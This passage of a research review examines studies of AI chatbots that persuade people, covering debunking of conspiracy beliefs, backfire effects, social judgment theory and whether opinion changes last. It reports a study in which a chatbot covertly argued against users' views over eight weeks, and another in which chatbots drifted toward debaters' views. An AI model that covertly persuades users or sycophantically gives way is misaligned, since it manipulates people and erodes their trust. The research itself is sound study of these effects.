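The 2022 experiments are less informative about entrenched views. The participants were ordinary online survey-takers, and the researchers did not seek out committed conspiracy believers. The result about importance also compares claims, not individual people. Corrections did not backfire more for claims that people on average thought important, but a few people who cared a great deal about one claim could have reacted differently without affecting that comparison much.

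### What a correction leaves behind

Corrections usually help, but they rarely remove all the effects of a false claim. Psychologists call what remains the continued influence effect. Someone may accept that a councillor never took a bribe, yet a week later attribute the councillor's vote for a new road to the bribe. The correction still moved the person in the right direction, so it didn't backfire.

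A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how easily people confuse the two. In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 results from 74 research reports, with 60,861 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The estimated effect was 0.19 standard deviations (*d* = 0.19), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

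L. H. Butler and colleagues objected that this figure averaged two different quantities. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim about a vaccine at 30 if they never see the claim, 60 if they see it, and 40 if they see it and then a correction.

- The correction effect is 60 − 40 = 20 points, which is how much the correction lowered belief.
- The persistence effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points, which is how much of the damage remained.

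Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effect a minus sign and pooled it with the correction effect. With equal weights, the example gives (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 points, although the correction undid two-thirds of the harm. Few people would guess from the words "not successful" that an overall result of zero means corrections removed half of the harm.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended pooling studies of correction with studies of persistence. They said that debunking means getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it, so a fair score should count how much of the belief remains. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both correction and persistence, and pooling let them use the rest. The published research also seemed to be missing correction studies that found weak effects and persistence studies that found little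 of the false belief left. These apparent gaps were in opposite directions, and the pooled results looked balanced.

Two biases that cancel out in an average can still distort both of the quantities being averaged, which weakens the last argument. Their definition also treats a negative overall score as a sign of backfire. In the example, a correction that lowered belief from 60 to 50 would score (10 − 20) ÷ 2 = −5, even though everyone who read it was better informed than they would have been without it.

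The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chan and Albarracin say they never claimed that corrections had no effect. They report that the correction effect alone was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), well below the 1.14 to 1.33 in their earlier analysis of misinformation in general. If researchers leave weak corrections unpublished, the true figure is even lower. The two sides also dispute how much the 2023 result misled people. Of 52 later papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections don't work, while Chan and Albarracin counted six. Neither side's numbers show that correcting scientific misinformation generally makes people believe it more.

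### Why false beliefs last anyway

If corrections rarely backfire, false beliefs must last so long for some other reason. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist mostly because of what people hear. People who visit unreliable websites seldom see the corrections. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from such a site also read the fact-check. When a correction does reach people, its effect often fades, while politicians and commentators they trust keep repeating the claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level.

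Nyhan therefore recommends putting pressure on the politicians who spread false claims, and finding credible people within a group to contradict them. A debunking dialogue addresses the individual believer, so it could answer that person's reasons without reducing the number of new false claims. If Nyhan is right, the main risk of such a dialogue is that it has too little effect.

### Chatbots and the defence budget

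A conversation might provoke people in a way that a short printed correction does not. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 8, how far defence spending should fall or rise, before and after at least six exchanges with a chatbot. One chatbot argued for lower spending, one for higher, and one was told to stay neutral. The analysis covered 336 people.

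On average, people moved in the directions the researchers expected. Ratings rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot arguing for an increase, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and by 0.44 with the one arguing for cuts. Only the chatbot arguing for an increase had an effect significantly different from the neutral one's.

Wise and colleagues also describe a backfire among people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's position. They say that a third of conservatives resisted the argument for cuts and that more than half of liberals resisted the argument for an increase. The neutral chatbot shows how many would have moved anyway:

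| Participants and chatbot | Wanted less spending than before | No change | Wanted more spending than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, arguing for cuts | 8 of 35 (23%) | 15 (43%) | 12 (34%) |
| Conservatives, neutral | 6 of 35 (17%) | 20 (57%) | 9 (26%) |
| Liberals, arguing for an increase | 7 of 62 (11%) | 32 (52%) | 23 (37%) |
| Liberals, neutral | 9 of 68 (13%) | 50 (74%) | 9 (13%) |

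The "more than half" of liberals are the 32 whose rating stayed the same. Seven liberals moved away from the chatbot's position, a slightly smaller share than moved in that direction with the neutral chatbot. The share who moved towards its position was nearly three times as large as with the neutral one, so these liberals were, if anything, being persuaded.

The evidence on conservatives is less clear. Twelve moved away from the chatbot arguing for cuts, compared with nine for the neutral one. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points fewer to 30 more, so the study can neither show a boomerang nor rule out a large one. The written comments don't settle it either, because eight of the twelve favoured moving money to other needs, such as repairing bridges, which is close to what the chatbot was arguing.

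Two other features of the study could hide a boomerang effect. Many liberals had already chosen the lowest rating, so they could not go lower. The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, because of connection errors, too few exchanges or unfinished questionnaires, and anyone who got angry and left would be among them.

The chatbots were supposed to use the same accurate facts, and the question was about policy, so any shift in the opposite direction among the conservatives would be a boomerang, not a backfire. Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory and ask for replications, but they also describe this backfire as more common than the usual kind, which goes well beyond what the counts support.

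### Anger, distrust and backfire

The average results of debunking dialogues don't show what the conversations were like for people who did not change their minds. Claire Wardle, Pete Brown and David Scales read the published transcripts of the 2024 debunking experiments to find out. They describe some of what they found in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026).

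Some unconvinced participants said only that they hadn't changed their minds. Others were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Several thought the chatbot was naive and told it that it believed whatever was written down or trusted official sources too readily. Others said that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots. Resistance was especially prominent among participants most invested in their theory.

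These reactions fit what social judgment theory predicts about committed people, and they are easy to mistake for backfire. Imagine the woman who is 90% sure that the moon landings were staged after a conversation that went badly. Several different things may have happened:

- Her belief is still at 90. The chatbot has wasted eight minutes of her time.
- She swore at it and then rated her belief at 82. People can be annoyed by an argument and still take in part of it.
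- She is still at 90 and has decided that chatbots are propaganda. Her belief about the moon is no worse, but she may now ignore a chatbot that gives her sound advice about a medicine.
- She is at 95, and would have been at 90 if she had never had the conversation. Only this is a backfire.

The transcripts can show the anger and the distrust, but not the last case. Wardle and colleagues say only that the beliefs of such people may have been reinforced. Even if the conversation did cause a rise in someone's stated belief, the answer might not be sincere. Nyhan notes that a minority of survey respondents give answers to express a feeling or to annoy the researchers, and someone who has just lost patience with an AI might answer 100 for either reason.

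There is a little evidence on how irritation affects the results. In an interview carried by To Vima, David Rand described unpublished experiments in which a debunking chatbot was affirming, neutral or condescending. The condescending version was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew it was an AI. When they thought it was a human expert, its manner made no difference. So condescension from a machine seems to weaken the effect without reversing it, at least on average.

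Wardle and colleagues are right that distrust should be measured as a separate harm. Researchers who measure only belief in the conspiracy theory would miss a person whose belief is unchanged but who is less willing to listen next time. Having both groups rate their trust in AI before and after would reveal this.

### How to find a small group that is made worse

The dialogues lower belief by 12 or 13 points on average, but they could still push a minority the other way. Counting people whose ratings rose is a poor way to find that minority. In the noise example, 24% appeared to rise when nobody truly did. If 5% of the participants had truly risen by 10 points while the rest fell by 10, the figure would be 26.6%. In a study with 1,000 people in the dialogue group, chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.6 percentage points.

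Asking each person four questions about the belief instead of one would halve the error in their average answer, from 10 points to 5, if the errors were independent. Then 8% of people would appear to believe more strongly if nobody truly did, and 12% would if the hidden 5% existed. A study of the same size could detect that difference if it had a good estimate of how large the errors were. The questions would also need to let people who start out certain report an increase.

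Researchers could also look for backfire in data they already have by comparing the share of each group that finishes above each point on the scale. Suppose 12% of the dialogue group finish above 95, compared with 8% of the comparison group. Unless the gap is due to chance, the dialogue must have pushed at least 4% of people above 95. This check can reveal harm but can't rule it out, because people the dialogue pulled down from above 95 would offset those it pushed up.

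The most convincing study would choose the vulnerable group in advance. Researchers would have to define that group by something they can measure before the conversation, such as distrust of AI, membership of a group built around the theory, or how central the theory is to a person's identity. They couldn't use anger during the conversation, because people in the comparison group don't talk to a debunker.

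Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 3 points in the vulnerable group, and changes in the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. They would need about 700 vulnerable people in the dialogue group and another 700 in the comparison group. If one believer in twenty is vulnerable, they would have to screen about 28,000 believers. A more precise measure that cut the standard deviation to 10 would reduce that number to about 7,000.

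Researchers could also have the same people discuss several false beliefs with a debunking chatbot, each on a different day, and have unrelated chats on other days. If the increases in belief are only noise, people whose ratings rise after one debunking dialogue should be no more likely than anyone else to show a rise after the next. If the same people's ratings keep rising after debunking but not after unrelated chats, then debunking does strengthen some people's false beliefs. The researchers would have to follow up with everyone who quit, since the people most likely to be made worse may also be the first to leave.

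## Does the size of the disagreement govern how far AI moves people?

Even if corrections rarely backfire, social judgment theory could still be right that messages far from a person's own view are less persuasive. A chatbot that tells a firm believer their theory is completely false might not backfire, but it might change their mind less than one that asks for a smaller concession. Researchers have hardly tested this with AI. Most of their studies show only whether people with strong beliefs moved more or less than people with weaker ones, not whether asking for a smaller change works better.

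### Strong beliefs and important ones

The 2024 debunking experiments excluded anyone who rated their belief in their theory below 50, so participants ranged from undecided to certain. Costello and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to see how the effect varied across that range. They describe it as U-shaped, and the pattern was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022), but they don't say in the text who moved most. The largest falls in belief were in the middle of the range if their graph plots a fall as a negative number, or at the two ends if the U describes the size of the effect. Either way, starting belief mattered little, since allowing for the curve explained only an extra 0.2% of the variation in people's responses.

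The effect varied more clearly with importance. The more a theory mattered to someone's understanding of the world, the less the dialogue lowered their belief in it. Among people who gave the highest rating for importance, the effect as first published was a fall of 5.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 11.35), less than half the average effect in the first experiment. A second analysis predicted the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics. For those who called their theory extremely important, the predicted falls ranged from 4.5 to 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7.

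This fits what social judgment theory says about involvement, though the average effect was still in the right direction. Involvement is different from believing many conspiracy theories. The tenth of participants who believed most strongly in the 15 well-known theories still moved by 9.07 points (2.73 to 15.44). The effect appeared weaker among people with higher general conspiracy belief, but that could have been due to chance.

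The 2026 correction gives no new figures for these patterns. Costello and colleagues still state in the summary of the corrected archive that the dialogues worked on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. But the interval for the 5.84-point result begins just above zero, the corrected sample is about 4% smaller, and the researchers now calculate their main intervals differently. A small change could make the result statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is weak evidence that the dialogue helps the most invested believers.

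The strongest challenge to the theory comes from *Dialogues on Democracy*, which found that the Republicans who most strongly denied the 2020 election result at the start moved the most. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hopkins and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In one dialogue the AI tailored its information to each person's claim, and in the other it also appealed to their values. Both dialogues lowered confidence in the claim compared with an unrelated dialogue and with a bare statement that the claim was wrong.

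These people should have been hard to persuade, since the belief concerns their own party's defeat. The two dialogues also worked about equally well, although an argument based on someone's own values ought to feel less distant than one based on facts alone. Whether these results show that distance doesn't matter depends on what a person's starting belief measures.

### Why starting belief is a poor measure of distance

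In a debunking dialogue, the AI nearly always argues that the theory is false, a position near 0. Someone who starts at 60 is therefore about 60 points from the AI, and someone who starts at 95 is about 95 points away. The distance varies only because people start with different levels of belief. The person at 95 may also know more about the theory, care more about it and have more friends who believe it, which makes the effect of distance hard to isolate. The 1957 prohibition study had the same weakness, because the listeners whose views were furthest from the message belonged to temperance groups.

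The experiments also included no small disagreements. Everyone in the 2024 studies started at 50 or above, at least about 50 points from the AI's position. If persuasion rises with distance and then falls, these studies could have missed the rise.

Even with a perfect measure of belief, several accounts predict similar results. This table shows how far an argument for 0 would lower belief under four of them:

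| Account | Starts at 50 | Starts at 75 | Starts at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give the message the same weight at every distance (*w* = 0.25) | 10.0 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| The weight falls quickly with distance (*w* = exp(−*D*/30)) | 7.9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| The weight falls slowly with distance (*w* = exp(−*D*/60)) | 15.1 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| People update by Bayes' rule on evidence that halves their odds | 16.7 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

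In the first row, everyone's belief falls by a fifth, so the person who starts at 95 drops the most points. The strongest election deniers may have moved most for the same reason, so their larger shift doesn't show that they were more open to argument.

The second row is the discounting curve from the earlier worked example, and it predicts that firm believers barely move. The fourth row also predicts a small change for them, but without any discounting for distance. Someone at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and halving those odds leaves 9.5 to 1, which is still about 90%. That person has given the evidence as much weight as the person who fell from 50% to 33%. A small change at the top of the scale therefore doesn't show that people dismiss distant messages.

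In the third row, more distant messages still get less weight, but the weight falls so slowly that the predicted changes are almost equal. A study would need very precise estimates to tell such a curve from a flat line. The theory doesn't specify how quickly the weight should fall, and *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) points out that quantitative versions of it have been scarce.

Regression to the mean also makes the people who gave the highest initial ratings look easiest to persuade. A comparison group removes this problem only if researchers compare people who started at the same level. For example, they need to compare the strongest election deniers in the dialogue group with equally strong deniers who talked about something else.

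### Chatbots that take the other side

A better approach is to vary which side the AI argues. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, so it supported some participants' views and opposed others'.

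Participants rated the model that disagreed with them as less competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Yet it moved their opinions further towards its position than an agreeing model moved other participants' opinions. Eder and colleagues had predicted the opposite. If the result is right, a chatbot can influence people who dislike its position and think poorly of its arguments, and developers can't measure how persuasive it is by asking its users.

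There are two reasons to doubt that disagreement caused the extra movement. The first is that someone who already strongly supports space exploration has little room left on the scale to become more supportive. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, offers the same explanation for a similar pattern in its results.

The other reason is random error. Nobody in the study had a neutral conversation, which would have shown how much answers change without persuasion. Suppose a woman's usual position on space exploration is 0.8 above neutral, but her first answers put her at 1.0. If the chatbot doesn't persuade her, her second answers will probably be about 0.8. The researchers will record a move of 0.2 towards the chatbot's position if it argued against space exploration, or 0.2 away from it if it argued in favour. This creates a gap of 0.4 between disagreeing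 and agreeing chatbots, although neither had any effect.

The study's overall result is more reliable because about as many people talked to a chatbot that opposed them as to one that agreed, so errors of this kind roughly cancel out across the sample. On average, people moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's position. The chatbots were therefore persuasive, but it is unclear how much of that shift came from people who disagreed with them. The statistics also contain apparent misprints. One result has a *p*-value of 0.001 and a confidence interval that includes zero, which can't both be right.

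Moral judgments might be harder to move than opinions about space exploration. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with another that kept to non-moral subjects.

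The persuasive chatbot argued for strictness if someone's rating was below 5, and for leniency if it was above 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Ratings in the control condition stayed at about 5.5. The changes were still there two weeks later.

This design always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also where random error would move their ratings. The control condition might not reveal the error, because it mixed high and low ratings. If the rating for one scenario drifts from 8 to 7.5 and the rating for another from 3 to 3.5, the average stays at 5.5.

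The changes may reflect noise in the first ratings rather than persuasion. The average first rating was about 6.1. The low ratings started 2.9 points below that and rose by 1.25, while the high ones started 1.4 above it and fell by 0.5. Both groups therefore moved between a third and a half of the way back to the average, as noisy ratings tend to do when people rate again. Persuasion could produce the same numbers, and Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this kind of drift. A clearer test would choose the chatbot's direction at random for each scenario, so that it sometimes urged a person who rated an act at 7 to go up to 9.

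These acts are also minor. Someone can become more forgiving of a manager who favours a relative without changing their view of fairness, let alone a conviction they share with a church or political movement.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

A chatbot can avoid the problem of distance by taking no position. In street epistemology, a questioner asks people how they reached a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) gave this role to an AI in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. The chatbot asked people for the reasons behind a conspiracy belief and then about any reservations they had, and offered no facts of its own.

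If people resist messages mainly because the messages are far from their own views, this approach should work best with committed believers, since it gives them nothing to reject. Belief fell on average after the conversation, but not significantly among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people in this second group were actually reporting how confident they were in the belief.

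The study compared ratings before and after but had no control group that talked about something unrelated. It also chose beliefs that people had rated at least 6 out of 10, so some ratings were probably high by chance. Two other results suggest that this matters. Belief fell by a similar amount among people who only wrote down their reservations, and even among those who wrote down reasons in favour of the theory. Belief also fell for ordinary claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

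The study can't show how much of this change the questions themselves caused. They may have had an effect, because people often think they understand something better than they do, and trying to explain it can show them the gap. But random error would produce the same pattern, including the lack of change among the most conspiracy-minded. Someone who believes most conspiracy theories and rates one at 8 will probably give a similar answer next time, while someone who doubts most of them is more likely to have given an unusually high answer and to give a lower one later.

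Argyle and colleagues tested a similar approach with proper comparison groups. Their two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, covered immigration and whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. In one version, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change, and was told not to introduce new arguments. This was often the weakest of the four methods tested, although the researchers had predicted it would work best, and it had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration. Avoiding open disagreement therefore doesn't seem to be enough to move people.

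### Why distance might matter less with AI

These studies show little sign of the steep decline in persuasion that social judgment theory predicts as disagreement grows, though none shows that the size of the disagreement is irrelevant. There are several possible reasons why AI might do better than a speech or pamphlet when the disagreement is large.

The simplest explanation is that an AI can supply more relevant evidence, which gives its message more weight in the averaging model. But this may not change the effect of distance, because extra evidence might help near and distant arguments equally. To show that evidence makes up for distance, researchers would need to remove the evidence and find that distant arguments lost more of their persuasive effect than near ones.

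The AI may also make a distant position feel closer by tailoring its message to the listener. Argyle and colleagues tested this tailoring by giving GPT-4 details such as a person's age, religion, occupation and politics. Some participants read a single message based on those details, while others read a general one. Another group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case directly. All the messages and conversations opposed the participant's initial view, unless the participant was neutral.

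The conversation tested the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory that people who think carefully about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, and that the resulting changes are larger and last longer. Having to reply should make people think harder, but it also gives people with strong views more chance to come up with objections, which could increase their resistance.

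The methods moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except for the motivational interviews on immigration. Neither customisation nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single general message, although the experiments could detect differences of about 2 points. The pattern was similar whether people started out liberal, conservative or neutral. This is evidence against the idea that AI overcomes large disagreements by using information about the people it is trying to persuade. The experiments didn't test the effect of the size of the disagreement, because they didn't vary how large a change in attitude the AI argued for.

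A third explanation is that people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so there was little point in trying to change its mind.

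This could weaken the link between distance and resistance. In the earlier calculation, a believer's rating rose from 90 to about 92 when they argued back strongly against a distant message. Without any counterarguments, the same message would lower it to about 85.

But hardly anyone's identity depends on when they exercise. Some participants in the debunking experiments argued furiously with the chatbot, so believing that a chatbot can't be persuaded doesn't stop everyone from trying. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI that people took for a human expert also did about as well as one they knew was an AI. This may not conflict with Tomaino's result, because people may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with an AI, whereas another participant seems worth arguing with. An experiment comparing all three on a subject people care about would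 test this explanation.

The last explanation is that people regard AI as an expert. The older experiments with T. S. Eliot and the Nobel Prize winner suggest that a trusted source can argue for a position further from the audience's own before persuasion weakens. Of the personal characteristics Costello and colleagues examined in 2024, only trust in AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger effects. But their model still predicted that belief would fall by 6.7 to 13.6 points among people with minimal trust in AI, so perceived expertise can't be the whole explanation.

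Other research also suggests that credibility matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 people who each discussed polarising topics with one of four leading models, and concluded that the models persuaded only some of them, partly through trust in AI.

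However, people's trust in an AI depends partly on what it tells them. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that people's existing beliefs were related to how reliable they considered an automated fact-checker after it had corrected them. The link was especially strong when the researchers had described the system as not highly accurate. Eder and colleagues' participants also trusted a chatbot less when it disagreed with them. An AI that argues for a position far from someone's own may therefore lose some of the credibility that would have made it persuasive. The loss could be too small to notice in one conversation but matter more for someone who talks with the same chatbot every week.

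### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment appears to have measured people's latitudes and randomly varied how far an AI's position was from theirs while keeping the evidence the same. The closest match to Sherif's curve comes from AI models talking to each other. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), three models played people whose opinions could differ by up to 2.0. They were most likely to change their opinions when they disagreed by 0.4 to 0.6. At the greatest distance, they did so only 8% to 24% of the time, depending on the model.

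Results from AI agents are weak evidence about how people change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with AI agents that had the same starting opinions, demographic details and personality scores, and found that the models were poor at reproducing how the people changed their minds. A model may also have been trained on many descriptions of social judgment theory, and could be reproducing what they predict.

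A proper test with people could use the minimum wage and work like this:

1. A week before the conversation, participants sort statements about the minimum wage using the own-categories procedure. This gives the researchers each person's latitudes and a measure of involvement.
2. A random draw decides whether the AI will argue for a figure the person accepts, one they have no firm view on, one they mildly object to or one they strongly reject. A fifth group talks with the AI about something else.
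3. The AI gives everyone in the first four groups the same checked facts about rents, pay and employment. Only its recommendation differs. For Ana, who wants $15, it might be $17, $22, $27 or $40.
4. Afterwards, participants give their preferred figure again and say what figure they think the AI supported. The second answer would show whether they misjudged its position.

The AI would have to keep to its figure throughout, which can't be taken for granted. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either debate controversial topics with a chatbot or read a fixed statement about them. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbots moved substantially towards the views of the people they were debating. A large disagreement can therefore shrink during a conversation because the AI has given way, and researchers who record only the AI's starting position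 would misjudge the size of the disagreement.

Even when the evidence is held constant, the same facts may support $22 better than $40. People may then reject the argument for $40 because it is weaker, rather than because it is further from their own view. Recruiting people with a wide range of starting views would help, because an argument for $22 is far from the view of someone who wants $10 but close to that of someone who wants $20. Researchers could then see how the same argument works at different distances. They could also repeat the experiment with positions below what people want.

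Social judgment theory predicts that Ana will move most when the AI recommends a figure near the edge of what she accepts, and less when it recommends one she rejects. Her colleague Ben also wants $15 but objects to anything above $16, so he should stop moving at a lower figure than she does. If people weigh distant arguments as heavily as near ones, both should move further as the AI's figure rises. If they respond only to the facts, the figure should make no difference.

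The same method could work for conspiracy theories. The AI would give everyone the same rebuttal, but tell some people that they should be a little less sure, others that the theory is probably false, and others that it is certainly false. If the modest conclusion worked better, developers could make a debunking chatbot more effective by having it claim less from the same evidence.

Such a study would be large but practical. Under the assumptions used earlier for backfire, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 700 people per group, or 3,500 for five groups. Testing whether highly involved people stop moving sooner would take roughly four times as many, about 14,000, if the difference were the same size. The British study of political persuasion recruited more than five times that larger number.

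## Do the changes last and appear outside experiments?

In most AI persuasion experiments, paid participants talk with a chatbot for a few minutes and give their opinion immediately afterward. Any change in opinion may fade within weeks. Even if it lasts, it may not affect what they do. Few people will sit through an argument with a chatbot unless they are paid.

### How long the changes last

Debunking dialogues still had an effect on conspiracy beliefs two months later, but political opinions seem to drift back sooner. In a British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained after a month. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to make people more or less sure of their views on issues such as housing and immigration. It lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make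 them more confident. People who are already confident have little room to move higher on the scale, which may partly explain the difference.

For a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for eighteen weeks. In the first study, 632 Americans rated a legal market in kidneys from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Some then wrote a paragraph explaining their view. The others talked with GPT-3.5, which argued for the market in one of four ways: by appealing to the overall good, to moral duty or to emotion, or by telling a story.

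All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. At seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable effect. At eighteen weeks, Sheen found an effect when combining the four kinds.

This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments. Only 449 people answered at seven weeks, or about 90 per group if the groups were equal, so a modest effect could easily be detected in one group and missed in another. The combined result at eighteen weeks also suggests that the effects of the other arguments may not have worn off completely, although 45% of the original participants had dropped out by then. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that relied on stories and feelings did much worse than one that used evidence, at least in the short term.

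Sheen also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, which would make it harder for them to notice later that a reason was false. Or people who had changed their minds may have found the conversation more memorable.

Sheen chose kidney markets partly because about 80% of economists supported them, compared with 44% of the public. The study shows that a short chat can have effects months later. But few people build their identity around kidney markets, so it doesn't show that a chat can have lasting effects on an entrenched view.

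### Changing minds and changing behaviour

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether AI models could persuade them in conversation to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political chat.

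The versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not tend to gain more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither could be distinguished from zero.

These correlations are imprecise. With only 15 points, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 could produce a result of 0.05, and with eight points the range is even wider. They also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign than people who didn't.

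Of the AI's strategies, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions the most but gained the fewest signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed opinions more, but they didn't gain more signatures.

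Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. In further analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mostly from people who already did. If this also holds for entrenched views, it might be easier for a chatbot to get the woman who doubts the moon landings to sign a petition against NASA than to make her less sure they were staged. A debunking dialogue could also correct a belief without changing the habits that go with it.

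Household spending shows a similar gap between understanding and action. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics and their explanations for inflation stayed largely the same. Many participants may have needed a plan for responding to inflation more than a new belief about it.

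Advice doesn't always change behaviour, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant acting as an adviser, and the rest with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The AI that outperformed professional fundraisers in an earlier experiment had instructions to raise money, which probably matters more than whether people like talking to it.

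### Whether people need a conversation

A leaflet or web page costs less than a chatbot and is easier to check for errors. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats around the 2024 American presidential election. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and explaining what is wrong with it before they come across it.

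The experiment recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the election. Some read an AI-written article about either voter fraud or errors in the voter rolls, while others got the same information through a chatbot. Comparison groups got material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles making false or misleading claims, including one about a lawsuit alleging that up to 11,000 non-citizens were registered in Nevada. The researchers questioned 4,385 of them again the week after the election.

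The chatbot and the article reduced people's confidence in the rumours by about the same amount, both immediately and after the election. The chatbot appeared to raise general trust in elections more than the article did, but only before election day. Knowing who had won probably outweighed any later effect, because voters tend to trust an election more when their side wins.

Only 10% of participants were assigned to the article, and some of those got the unrelated material, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot. The participants were also ordinary voters, not people chosen because they firmly believed the rumours.

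Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation in their British study. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that their chatbots could add new facts with every reply, whereas Linegar and colleagues gave both groups the same information. The conspiracy experiments fall between these two results, because a single message that answered a person's own reasons kept most of the dialogue's effect.

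Conversation therefore seems to help mainly by giving people more information and showing which information they need. Someone who can put the right facts on a page may not need a chatbot, and more people may be willing to read a page than to debate a chatbot.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

People usually open a chatbot because they want help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could influence them in the course of ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

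- The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy. It didn't raise the policy itself, but waited until the subject came up naturally.
- The second group used the same chatbot without this instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

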